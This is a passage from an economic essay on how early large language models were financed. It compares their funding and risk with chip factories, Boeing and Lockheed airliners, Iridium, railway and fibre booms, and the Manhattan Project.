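France took no financial risk in the investor's sense, because it expected no money back even if BLOOM succeeded. If BLOOM had failed, France would have lost the other research that Jean Zay could have run in that time. Arrow wanted this kind of funder for research. But BLOOM appeared more than two years after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 that such a model would work, so it is weak evidence of whether a public body would have paid to go first. At the end of 2022, Cottier estimated only a 10% chance that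 a Western state agency would give a university group $10 million or more for a language model within five years.

### AI21, Naver and the Chinese models

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, fits the capital explanation less well. It had reportedly raised $34.5 million in total before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and Cottier thinks the model cost a few million dollars to train. That was a large share of its money, but ordinary venture capital could cover it. AI21 offered the model only through its own online service. By April 2022 the company had raised $118.5 million in total, so the risk did not deter investors.

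AI21 probably finished training about a year after the GPT-3 paper. Its investors could see that a model of this size worked and that OpenAI was selling access to one, so their risk was mainly commercial. A company that had raised only about a ten-thousandth of the value of Alphabet's assets could evidently afford to reach GPT-3's level in 2021. This makes it more likely that so few laboratories tried earlier because they lacked proof that such a model would work, rather than because they lacked money.

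Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, had about $13 billion in assets and did not need a sponsor. It introduced a new supercomputer in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. It is unclear whether its HyperClova model matched GPT-3. One database lists the model's training compute as 5.4E22 FLOP, while Cottier estimates about ten times more and gives only even odds that it was as capable as GPT-3.

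In China, companies, universities and state-backed laboratories often shared the work. Huawei built PanGu-alpha with Peking University, the start-up Recurrent AI and the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. The model had more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on only about 40 billion tokens, using a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier cannot tell whether the team ran out of time or money or hit a technical problem. Peng Cheng also supplied computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, although Baidu was rich enough to buy its own. Cottier found no sign that the server maker Inspur had outside help with its model, Yuan 1.0.

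GLM-130B is the best evidence that a lack of compute held universities back. A group at Tsinghua University led the project, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) lent it 768 A100 GPUs, eight times as many as EleutherAI had. The group began training in May 2022 and by August had a model that Cottier considers probably better than GPT-3.

### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had built GPT-3, and they believed in scaling, but the company had no computers or product. In May 2021 it raised $124 million, two and a half times Cottier's estimate of the cost of all of GPT-3's compute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on the dangers of advanced AI, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested.

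A second round in April 2022 brought in $580 million, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister firm, Alameda Research, both controlled by Sam Bankman-Fried. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were large donors to effective altruism, a movement that treats the risks of AI as one of the world's most important problems. They had reasons beyond profit to want a laboratory that took safety seriously.

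It is hard to say how much those reasons mattered. Unlike OpenAI's first investors, Anthropic's investors bought shares with no cap on their returns, so somebody who cared only about money could have made the same investment. However, few venture capital firms were offering such sums to a year-old research company.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after the investment, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Prosecutors said that customers' deposits had paid for the Anthropic shares. If so, the losses FTX seemed willing to tolerate would have fallen on customers who had never agreed to the investment.

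FTX's bankruptcy managers inherited a stake of just under 8% in Anthropic. They sold about two-thirds of it for $884 million in March 2024 and the rest for $452 million a few months later, before most of Anthropic's rise in value. The total of $1.34 billion was 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and it went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

Anthropic was exposed to a serious financing risk because FTX supplied 86% of its second round. It was lucky to have received the money before FTX failed. If FTX had promised the same sum in yearly instalments, Anthropic would have lost most of it.

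### A hedge fund's profits

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, avoided this problem because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, already owned a profitable business. He had co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. In 2021 High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 A100 GPUs for roughly 1 billion yuan ($155 million), about two-thirds of what the hardware for the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI probably cost. The fund could use the chips for its trading research, so it would not have lost its whole investment if they had proved useless for language models.

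High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr that venture capital firms were a poor fit because they wanted to get their money out quickly. In 2024 he told the same site that American bans on exporting advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. A laboratory with plenty of money can therefore still be unable to get the computers it needs.

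The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This is less than half of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run, although V3 used about ten times as much compute. Many people wrongly quoted the figure as the cost of the whole project, as they had with Lambda's figure for GPT-3. The report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes the price of the cluster.

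### The gap between companies and universities

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, when neural networks trained on GPUs began to win competitions, large technology companies and universities in the world's top 50 increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while universities ranked between 201 and 500 lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed blame unequal access to computing. The timing fits, but they did not observe how much computing each author used, and unequal access to data or staff could have had a similar effect.

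*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. It also reports that the share of new American AI doctorates who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020, a figure that *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also cites. Universities were losing researchers as well as falling behind in computing power, and the two are connected because anyone who wants to train large models has to work somewhere that has the chips.

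Universities look less disadvantaged in counts of papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies. Universities averaged nearly as many papers each as companies did, 7.9 compared with 8.7. But a university can publish a paper about a model without having trained one, so these figures do not show that it could afford to. The averages also obscure how heavily publication was concentrated in a few institutions. Google and Microsoft published the most, followed by Tsinghua, Meta and Stanford.

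*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) studied AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025 and found a widening divide, with collaboration between universities and companies below the normal level on its index. Sponsorship like Zhipu AI's at Tsinghua seems to have remained unusual.

### Why cheaper training did not close the gap

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls quickly. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's calculation that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that Karpathy could beat the result in January 2026 for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, which might seem fast enough to let everyone catch up.

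Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it does not. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f(i)

where i is the money invested in training compute and f depends on the price of chips and the efficiency of the training method. When f improves, a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it. They call this the access effect. The same improvement also gives the richest laboratory a better model for its money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spender therefore still reaches each new ability first.

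If everyone has the same chips and methods, the delay between a leader and a follower depends only on the ratio of their budgets:

delay in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(r)

Here r is the factor by which the cost of reaching a given ability falls each year. If r is 2.5, a laboratory that spends $1 million reaches an ability five years after one that spends $100 million. If the leader also multiplies its spending by 2.4 each year, the historical rate for the largest training runs, a follower with a fixed budget falls almost another year behind every year. The 2.5 figure is Karpathy's and comes from seven years of work on one small, well-understood model, so r could be quite different for new models. If r were 5, the initial delay would be just under three years and would still grow by about six months a year.

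Pilz and colleagues point out several exceptions. Leaders increasingly keep their methods secret, which lengthens the delay. Followers catch up on tasks that have a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s and extra spending improves accuracy very little.

Their theory also takes each organisation's spending as given. It explains well why EleutherAI came after OpenAI, but not why Google did, since Google could have spent more and chose not to.

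Followers can also avoid the cost of training if a developer releases its model's parameters, as BigScience did with BLOOM. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model themselves. Running BLOOM for a day on rented chips would cost about $240 and produce about 150 million words.

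## Comparison with chip factories, airliners and satellite telephones

Companies in other industries had staked large sums on a single untried product long before OpenAI trained GPT-3. Boeing came close to bankruptcy over the 747 airliner, and the backers of Iridium, a satellite telephone network, lost almost everything they put in. If the first large language models took exceptional wealth or exceptional nerve, they should resemble these projects. Six questions make the comparison possible. For GPT-3 the answers are:

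1. How large was the outlay beside the sponsor's resources? On Cottier's central estimate, all the compute cost $49 million, less than half a day's profit for Microsoft.
2. Could the sponsor pay in stages? Mostly yes, because OpenAI could train smaller models first.
3. How predictable was the technical result? OpenAI could forecast the model's error fairly well, but not what the model would be able to do.
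4. What would the assets fetch after a failure? Microsoft would still have had a supercomputer. OpenAI would have had a disappointing model.
5. How long until revenue? The project took about three months, and OpenAI was selling access to the model before the end of 2020. Nobody had ordered it in advance, though.
6. Who would have borne the loss? Mainly Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

### Chip factories

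A chip factory cost about $4 million around 1970, according to SemiWiki. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) cites an industry estimate of roughly $7 billion for 2017. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) puts the cost of the most advanced factories at $10 billion to $20 billion. One of the newest circuit-printing machines can cost more than $400 million, eight times Cottier's estimate for all of GPT-3's compute.

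Chipmakers quote a rule, named after the investor Arthur Rock, that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, or 19% a year. Fab prices for 1970 and 2017 imply about 17%, and Thompson and Spanuth found 11% for the most recent 25 years, or 13% including the cost of developing each new manufacturing process. Chip sales grew by only 5% a year, so a firm could keep up only by taking customers from its rivals. The number of firms with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16, and one of the four, GlobalFoundries, then gave up on the next generation. Thompson and Spanuth find it "very plausible" that rising costs caused the exits. They base this on a rough calculation of market shares and did not study why each firm left.

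The cost of the largest training runs has grown far faster than the cost of a fab. It has multiplied by 2.4 each year, while the cost of a fab took eight years to grow that much. Yet the number of organisations able to build a model like GPT-3 rose from one in 2020 to eleven by September 2022. This count is not directly comparable with the number of companies making leading-edge chips, because GPT-3 is a fixed standard while the leading edge in chips kept advancing. Even so, the need for capital was clearly not yet keeping companies out of language models as it had kept them out of advanced chips. Sutton's theory, in which rivals' spending raises the cost of competing at the leading edge, fits chips in those years much better than it fits language models.

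Chipmakers also commit a much larger share of their revenue. *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on plant and equipment. By comparison, Microsoft's first $1 billion for OpenAI was less than 1% of its annual revenue. A fab takes several years to build, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), so the company has to commit the money long before it can be sure of demand.

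The two cases are alike in other ways. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, gave chipmakers a trend to plan around, roughly as scaling laws did for laboratories. Engineers still had to solve the problems at each step. A chipmaker can also stop after any generation without losing everything, because it can keep selling older chips or sell the factory to a company content to make them. EmbeddedRelated describes a long history of such factory sales. The squeeze applies only at the leading edge. Across chips of every kind, the ten largest manufacturers have only about half the world's capacity, according to the OECD.

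TSMC spreads its risk by making chips for many designers, including Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. Cloud companies similarly spread theirs by renting computing power to many customers, including AI laboratories. When OpenAI rented GPUs by the hour, the chipmaker had already taken the risk of building the factory, and Microsoft had taken the risk of buying the chips. These companies had built their capacity mostly for other customers, and they did much to keep the price of entry low in 2020.

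### Three chipmakers pay for a supplier's research

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers. In 2012 it was developing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print finer circuits, and others for wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300. Three of its customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to this research over five years. Intel promised €829 million of that and also committed to advance orders for the machines, according to Semiconductor Digest.

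The three companies also bought 23% of ASML's shares for €3.85 billion, but Silicon Semiconductor reported that ASML would return all the cash from the share sale, so only the €1.38 billion was new money for research. Intel contributed about €166 million a year. By Thompson and Spanuth's figures, Intel was spending an average of some $18 billion a year on research and new fabs, so its contribution was roughly 1% of that spending.

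This is the closest parallel to Microsoft's support for OpenAI. In both cases a rich company paid a smaller specialist to develop something the rich company could not easily make itself. Both sponsors also took a financial stake in the specialist, so they would gain if it prospered. But the two cases differ in several ways.

ASML's customers paid for something their competitors could buy too. ASML said the results would benefit the whole industry and were "not restricted" to the companies that had paid. Microsoft wanted an advantage over Google and negotiated exclusive rights. CoreWeave's sponsorship of EleutherAI is closer to the ASML programme in this respect, since anyone could download the resulting model.

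Intel paid ASML for research and would later pay again for the machines. Microsoft, by contrast, sold computing to OpenAI while funding it, so part of its investment came back as revenue whether or not the research succeeded. Microsoft could also veto major decisions at OpenAI, whereas the chipmakers could vote their ASML shares only in exceptional circumstances (ASML, 2012).

The largest difference is the kind of risk. Chipmakers knew they would want machines that printed finer circuits. A TSMC executive cited the rising cost of making wafers as the reason for joining, and Intel was willing to place orders before the machines existed. But nobody knew whether ASML could get the machines to work. The EUV machines eventually worked, but chipmakers never adopted the larger wafers. OpenAI, by contrast, was fairly confident that GPT-3 would work but had very little idea who would pay for it.

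### Boeing's 747

In 1965, after losing a competition to build a large military transport, Boeing began the 747, which was to be more than twice the size of any earlier airliner. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), a NASA history that draws heavily on John Newhouse's *The Sporty Game*, describes how Boeing paid for it. During 1966 the company assembled about $1 billion. It raised $420 million by selling shares and debt, arranged $400 million of bank credit, and asked airlines for half the price of each plane before delivery instead of the usual quarter or less. Pan American World Airways, which placed the first order, for 25 planes at $531 million, was to pay as much as $275 million in advance.

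The $1 billion was about twelve times Boeing's profit for 1968, which Time's *Boeing captures the cruise missile contract and dominates world aviation* puts at $83 million. The $1 billion did not cover the project, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission estimates cost $2 billion, including $200 million for a new factory.

Boeing could not build a tenth of a 747 to find out whether the full plane would fly. The planned weight rose from 655,000 pounds in April 1966 to 710,000 by June 1967, and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, had to promise more power on the same schedule. Boeing used 87 engines in testing and destroyed 60 of them. The engine casing also bent out of shape, a fault that appeared only after hundreds of hours in the air. By 1969 otherwise finished planes were coming out of the factory with no engines, and workers hung cement blocks on the wings to stop the planes tipping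 over.

Boeing could not collect the balance due on planes it could not deliver. In March 1970 it had $800 million of aircraft at the factory, just as a recession was ending airlines' demand for new ones. Its bank debt reached $1.2 billion, then a record for any company, and its total debts exceeded its net worth. It cut the workforce of its airliner division from 83,700 to 20,750, and unemployment around Seattle reached 14%. William Allen, who had approved the project as Boeing's president, later said it was really too large a project for the company.

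Boeing survived by building its smaller airliners more efficiently and selling improved versions of them. Orders for the 747 later increased, and by 1978 the company was strong enough to launch two new models at once. The shareholders kept their company and the banks got their money back, but tens of thousands of workers lost their jobs because of a bet that eventually succeeded.

Like GPT-3, the 747 was an enlargement of a proven design, and some of its problems appeared only at full size. But Boeing had to wait nearly four years between the first order and the first passenger service, long enough for demand to weaken. It also had a great advantage over OpenAI, because airlines had signed contracts and paid deposits before it built the factory. Boeing took on much more technical risk than OpenAI but, when it made its decision, seemed to face much less commercial risk.

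### Lockheed's L-1011

Lockheed went into wide-body airliners after losing a government contest to build a supersonic passenger plane. Its L-1011 was smaller than the 747 and depended on a new engine from Rolls-Royce, which had agreed in 1968 to develop it for a fixed $156 million. Rolls-Royce planned to save weight with carbon-fibre fan blades, but they broke when engineers fired chicken carcasses at them to simulate bird strikes, and the company had to go back to titanium. By early 1971 the expected development cost was at least $408 million, and Rolls-Royce was bankrupt.

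Lockheed nearly went bankrupt too. Switching to an American engine would have taken a year and cost $100 million. Its banks refused to lend more without a government guarantee, which Congress approved in August 1971 by margins of three votes in the House and one in the Senate. The guarantee covered up to $250 million in loans, and the airlines advanced another $100 million.

*Implementation Of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, a December 1972 report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, shows that Lockheed still had $914 million tied up in the L-1011 in June 1972, when the whole company had a net worth of $261 million. Lockheed expected to recover its costs after selling about 275 planes and had firm orders for 117.

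Lockheed went on to build about 250, over 90% of that target, but still lost $2.5 billion, according to Aviation Week's *Why Lockheed Exited The Passenger Aircraft Market*. It closed the production line in 1983 and left the airliner business. The target had been far too low because it assumed costs and prices that never materialised. GAO itself later called the earlier cost forecasts optimistic. Lockheed also lost money because it was competing with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a nearly identical plane on sale at the same time. The US National Academies concluded that this competition forced both makers to charge unrealistically low prices.

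The shareholders of Lockheed and Rolls-Royce bore much of the loss, along with British taxpayers, whose government took over Rolls-Royce's engine business. American taxpayers gained money because Lockheed paid fees for the guarantee. GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1978) reports that the guarantee ended in October 1977, when the banks replaced it with ordinary credit.

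Laboratories also depended on a supplier, but switching was technically easier for them than for aircraft makers. An airframe designed around one engine cannot easily take another, while OpenAI moved its Dota project from Microsoft's cloud to Google's in 2018. OpenAI's tie to Azure after 2019 was contractual. The cost of a training run is also easier to predict than the cost of developing a jet engine, because engineers can calculate the compute in advance. Crashes and idle chips add to the cost, but seldom by as much as at Rolls-Royce, where it grew by a factor of 2.6.

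The L-1011 is most like early language models in the market it faced. Two companies had independently spent huge sums on almost the same product, so customers could use an offer from one to get better terms from the other. A developer that copied GPT-3 in 2021 or 2022 ran the same risk.

Lockheed's result was closer to normal than Boeing's. The National Academies wrote in the 1980s that an airliner typically absorbed cash for four to six years before bringing much in, and that recovering the investment often took 10 to 15. They also cited one industry insider's judgement that only two of 22 jet airliners had made a profit, both of them Boeings, though The Economist would have added a third. Such counts are hard to check from manufacturers' accounts. Aircraft companies still kept entering the competition, and Newhouse thought betting the company was central to it, according to The Air Current's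 *Revisiting The Sporty Game 36 years later*.

### Iridium

Iridium set out to provide telephone calls from anywhere on Earth through 66 satellites in low orbit. Motorola led the project, and investors and lenders supplied much of the money. They spent more than $5 billion before the first customer could make a call, because a global service needs a nearly complete network. A handset cost $3,000 and calls cost $3 to $8 a minute, according to a case summary from the National Science Foundation.

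Iridium's satellites worked, and SatNews' *An Iridium Story of Never Say Die* (2009) calls the system "technologically flawless but pricey". By Iridium's own account, it needed a million subscribers in its first year and had 62,000 after nine months, or one for every $80,000 invested. While Motorola was building the network, ordinary mobile phones had become small and cheap, and they now worked in most places where people wanted to make calls. Schieffer and Chen (2017), in *Iridium Global Satellite Phone System*, also blame many marketing mistakes.

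In August 1999 Iridium defaulted on more than $1.5 billion of loans and filed for bankruptcy two days later, as Furniss reported at the time. No one would pay close to what the satellites had cost, because they could do only one job and were expensive to run. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, Motorola had already uploaded the software to bring them down when a group of investors bought the system for $25 million, 0.5% of what it had cost. The original investors got back less than 1% of their money. The buyers made the network profitable with a two-year, $72 million government contract and a new focus on industrial customers.

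Of these examples, Iridium best illustrates commercial risk, because it failed even though its engineering was sound. A scaling law would not have removed that risk for early language models. A model could have performed as forecast and still attracted too few buyers at its price.

A laboratory was less exposed to such a failure for two reasons. GPT-3 took about three months to build, so its market had far less time to disappear in the meantime. OpenAI's investors also provided money it never had to repay, whereas Iridium's loans came with subscriber targets that it missed almost at once. Poor sales of GPT-3 would have made it hard for OpenAI to raise more money but would not by themselves have put it in default.

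### What a failed project leaves behind

For the owner of the chips, a language model is a safer investment than a satellite network because GPUs can do other work if the model fails. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues assume, Microsoft's $240 million supercomputer would still have been worth about $220 million, or 92% of its original price, after a failed 92-day project. Iridium's creditors sold its satellite network for 0.5% of its original cost.

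The argument does not apply to a laboratory that rents its chips. For OpenAI, a failed run would have been as much a sunk cost as a satellite launch, though OpenAI would have kept the model's parameters and whatever its researchers had learned. General-purpose chips therefore made it easier for Microsoft to supply the computing, but they did not reduce OpenAI's risk.

The chips also keep their value only if enough other people want them, as they did in 2020. Thompson and Spanuth note that GPUs served a broad range of uses, and that in 2018 the new entries on the list of the world's 500 largest supercomputers got more of their performance from specialised processors such as GPUs than from ordinary ones. Scientists could have run simulations on Microsoft's machine. Chips that a company designs for its own needs are less flexible, and bringing one into production with the latest technology cost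 about $80 million in 2018, more than all the compute for GPT-3.

Later clusters offer less protection. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, and OpenAI was planning a machine with 400,000 of their successors, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. If one model failed, other AI companies could still use the chips. If demand for AI as a whole collapsed, the chips' owners would all try to sell at once, and scientists could use only a fraction of them at most.

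### The size of the bets

Boeing had gambled before the 747. Fortune's *The selling of the 707* (1957) reported that the company was putting $185 million into its first jet airliner, $36 million more than its net worth the year before. The table compares the money put into the 707 and the L-1011 with the money behind GPT-3. Microsoft's net worth is the shareholders' equity in its accounts for June 2019.

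| Commitment | Amount | Sponsor's net worth | Share of net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's 707, 1957 | $185 million | $149 million | 124% |
| Lockheed's L-1011, June 1972 | $914 million | $261 million | 350% |
| Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion | $102 billion | 1% |
| GPT-3's compute, 2020 | $49 million | $102 billion (Microsoft) | 0.05% |

An airliner program includes a factory and years of production, so it is fairer to compare it with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI than with a single model. Lockheed's commitment was still about 350 times as large relative to the company's size. GPT-3 was a far greater financial burden for OpenAI itself, which needed a sponsor as badly as Lockheed needed its banks, but Microsoft could have lost its investment with little effect on its finances.

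By the standards of the aircraft industry, the first frontier language models required little capital and little tolerance for financial risk from a large backer.

Boeing's history suggests another reason a rich company might hold back. In 1963 President Kennedy offered government money for a supersonic airliner if manufacturers paid at least a quarter of the development cost. He capped the government's share at $750 million, so the manufacturers' share would have been about $250 million. They objected strongly, and Allen told the government that it would have to pay more. Three years later Allen raised $1 billion for the 747. He may partly have been bargaining in 1963, since he had nothing to lose by asking the government for better terms. But airlines were eager to buy the 747 and unenthusiastic about supersonic planes, and Boeing was willing to risk the company only on the plane it expected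 to sell.

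## Comparison with railways, optical fibre and state programmes

Thousands of investors can share the cost of a risky technology, as they did for Britain's railways, or a government can pay for it without seeking a profit, as the United States did for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Neither method depends on one company's finances, and both have raised far more money than anyone spent on early language models. The six questions about aircraft makers and Iridium also apply to these cases.

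### The railway mania

In the 1840s, British railway promoters raised money directly from the public, often through newspaper advertisements. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, reports that almost all the capital came from private sources, mostly individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. In 1847, the peak year, investors put about £44 million into railways, which was 7.3% of national output and more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. Odlyzko's totals for the whole boom range from 15–20% of a year's output in one paper to more than a quarter in another. Cottier's figure of $49 million for GPT-3's compute was about 0.0002% of American output in 2020.

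Railway investors put down a small deposit and paid the rest in instalments as construction went on, so the deposit was in effect an option on the full investment. Stopping later was much harder, because an unfinished railway earned nothing. In 1850, shareholders who had lost all enthusiasm were still paying, since a finished line would at least bring in a little money.

By 1845 everybody could see that trains worked, but investors overestimated how much revenue they would bring in. British railways took in about £6 million that year, and Odlyzko calculates that investors' plans implied about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

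The official forecasts were more modest than the investors' hopes, at about 7% a year on capital, but they were still too high. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. For every £100 of planned capital, a 7% profit required £11.67 of revenue a year:

forecast return = 11.67 × 0.60 ÷ 100 = 7%

actual return = 11.67 × 0.65 × 0.50 ÷ 150 = 2.5%

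The 0.65 stands for revenue 35% below forecast. The industry's accounts give almost the same result, since half of the railways' 1850 revenue of £12.7 million was 2.6% of the £246 million invested by then. British government bonds paid about 3% with much less risk.

An index of railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë's shares, issued at £50, had risen to £120 and then dropped to £20. Holders of ordinary shares, like the Brontës, bore most of the loss, while lenders and preference shareholders nearly always did well.

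Railway investors in the 1840s had some reason for optimism. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that a railway boom in the 1830s had been profitable despite its size, equivalent to about $2 trillion in a modern economy as large as America's. Companies had forecast demand by counting the traffic on existing roads and canals, and their forecasts had been remarkably accurate. The same method failed badly in the 1840s, so investors had a bad revenue forecast even though the technology was proven. OpenAI had a good technical forecast but, as far as the public record shows, no revenue forecast.

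The railways themselves survived, and Britain's network grew from 2,044 miles of line in 1843 to 7,336 in 1852. By 1905 railway revenue had reached £109 million, far more than the investors of the 1840s had expected, but it came half a century too late to benefit them.

### The fibre boom

American telecommunications went through a similar boom and bust. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and argue that new technology and new regulation made demand forecasts unreliable. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance fibre networks at around $100 billion, or about 1% of American output in 2000. The railway mania was more than ten times larger relative to the economy.

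The technical risk of optical fibre was also low. Engineers knew that the cables would carry data, and a company could build one route at a time. But most of the capacity had no customers. Deseret News reported in *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use in June 2001. *Dark fiber* (2017) repeats the journalist Om Malik's estimate that $750 billion was lost in the bust, but that figure covers the whole telecommunications industry, so most of the loss did not come from laying cable.

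Sources disagree about how much of the fibre was ever used. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* reports that telecom networks eventually used all of it. A contributor to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, had the impression that companies left much of the fibre from around 2000 unused because better fibre came on the market. The Communications of the ACM also describes miles of cable from the 1990s that still carry no data, even as companies lay new lines. Total use therefore looks unlikely. Even a partly used network could benefit other people, and Duke University's *Caution and Opportunity* credits this one with greatly lowering the cost of internet access, often at the expense of those who had paid for the network.

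### Bubbles that leave something useful behind

The economist Carlota Perez (2002) found this pattern in every major technological revolution since the eighteenth century. In Perez's account, speculators first pay for the new infrastructure, then a crash ruins many of them, and established businesses spend the following decades using the infrastructure.

The speculators might be necessary because, as the venture capitalist and economist William Janeway argues in *Two Innovation Economies*, nobody can imagine the most valuable uses of a network before it exists. Careful investors want to know where the revenue will come from, so they should refuse to pay for the network. Speculators do not need to know, because they plan to sell their shares at a higher price. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's terms, a boom removes financing risk for a while, since each investor can count on the next one to invest.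 In a 2012 lecture at the LSE, Janeway said that the main virtue of a market economy, when innovation drives its growth, is "the ability to tolerate unavoidable waste".

In *Productive Bubbles*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Janeway warns that the consequences are likely to be devastating if credit pays for the speculation and the losses reach the banks. Harford (2025) reports in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that the historian William Quinn thinks Britain avoided this combination in the 1840s. But according to Odlyzko, Britain's financial system seemed close to collapse in the autumn of 1847, and many people at the time partly blamed the railways' demand for money.

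Quinn's more basic objection is that the railways did not need a bubble. Governments in much of Europe planned their rail networks centrally, while competing promoters left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. This seems to me the best argument against treating the waste as unavoidable.

Supporters of productive bubbles also have to explain why investors should pay for benefits that go mostly to others. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If that average applied to a $50 million project with a one-in-ten chance of success, a success would have to be worth $13.5 billion to society for the backers to break even. Many projects that are good for society would then be bad investments. DeLong points out in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive;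 Builders; & Bots* that some overbuilding is wasteful, and that the investors losing money on it can't tell it from the useful kind.

### Do language models fit the pattern?

The language models built before 2022 fit it badly. A handful of sponsors paid for them, and Microsoft alone had supplied 85% of OpenAI's capital. The public could not buy OpenAI's shares, so there was no crowd of speculators hoping to resell them. The models were also not lasting infrastructure. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private, and falling costs soon made the model cheap to match, so later developers benefited mainly from knowing that it worked.

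OpenAI considered joining a speculative cryptocurrency boom through a token sale, but abandoned the plan. Anthropic did benefit from such a boom through FTX's investment, so cryptocurrency speculation funded some early work on language models, but only as a by-product.

The data-centre building that followed ChatGPT is a better match. In September 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* put the large technology companies' planned spending at $364 billion to $400 billion, more than three times what the fibre networks had cost, before adjusting for inflation. O'Trakoun (2025) found in *Seeing Double* that spending on data-centre buildings nearly tripled in the ten quarters after late 2022, while construction of communications facilities grew by only 8% in the ten quarters after early 1995 and did not surge until 1999. Investment in equipment grew at similar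 rates in the two periods, though the AI figure covers all information-processing equipment and software.

The AI companies' motives differ from those of the railway speculators. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) argues that heavy investment is each large company's best choice whatever its rivals do, because falling behind could destroy the company, while overspending would only cost it money. Microsoft reasoned in much the same way when it first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The paper still describes the result as a productive bubble and predicts that the infrastructure will outlast many of the firms that paid for it. Janeway's article *In Search of the AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals* (Project Syndicate, 2025) adds that chipmakers, cloud companies and laboratories now finance one another in a loop, as Microsoft and OpenAI did on a small scale when OpenAI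 spent Microsoft's investment on Azure.

Much of this infrastructure will not last as long as a railway. Price of Thinking's *The boom* notes that rails last a century and fibre lasts for decades, while the largest cloud companies write off their AI servers over five to six years. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry think two or three years would be more realistic. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose 28% of their value each year, which would leave $100 of chips worth $19 after five years and less than $4 after ten. If demand took ten years to catch up, later users would have the buildings and power connections but hardly any useful computers. Odlyzko rejects the railway comparison for another reason, telling Harford that people at least understood what railways were supposed to do.

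### The bomb and the Moon

Governments can pay for technology that will never earn a profit. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost of the American atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946 at $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 prices), about 15 times the first estimate of roughly $148 million. Spending peaked at 0.4% of national output. Few people outside the project could object to the cost, because leaders in Congress had given the War Department what amounted to unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

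The US government was so unsure which route to a bomb would work that it paid for two at once, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. If each route had an independent 50% chance of working, building both would have raised the chance of a bomb to 75%. Because the government feared a German bomb, it did not have to ask, as a company would, whether the extra 25 percentage points would earn back the cost of a second set of factories. At Microsoft and Google, by contrast, parallel efforts competed for the same scarce machines.

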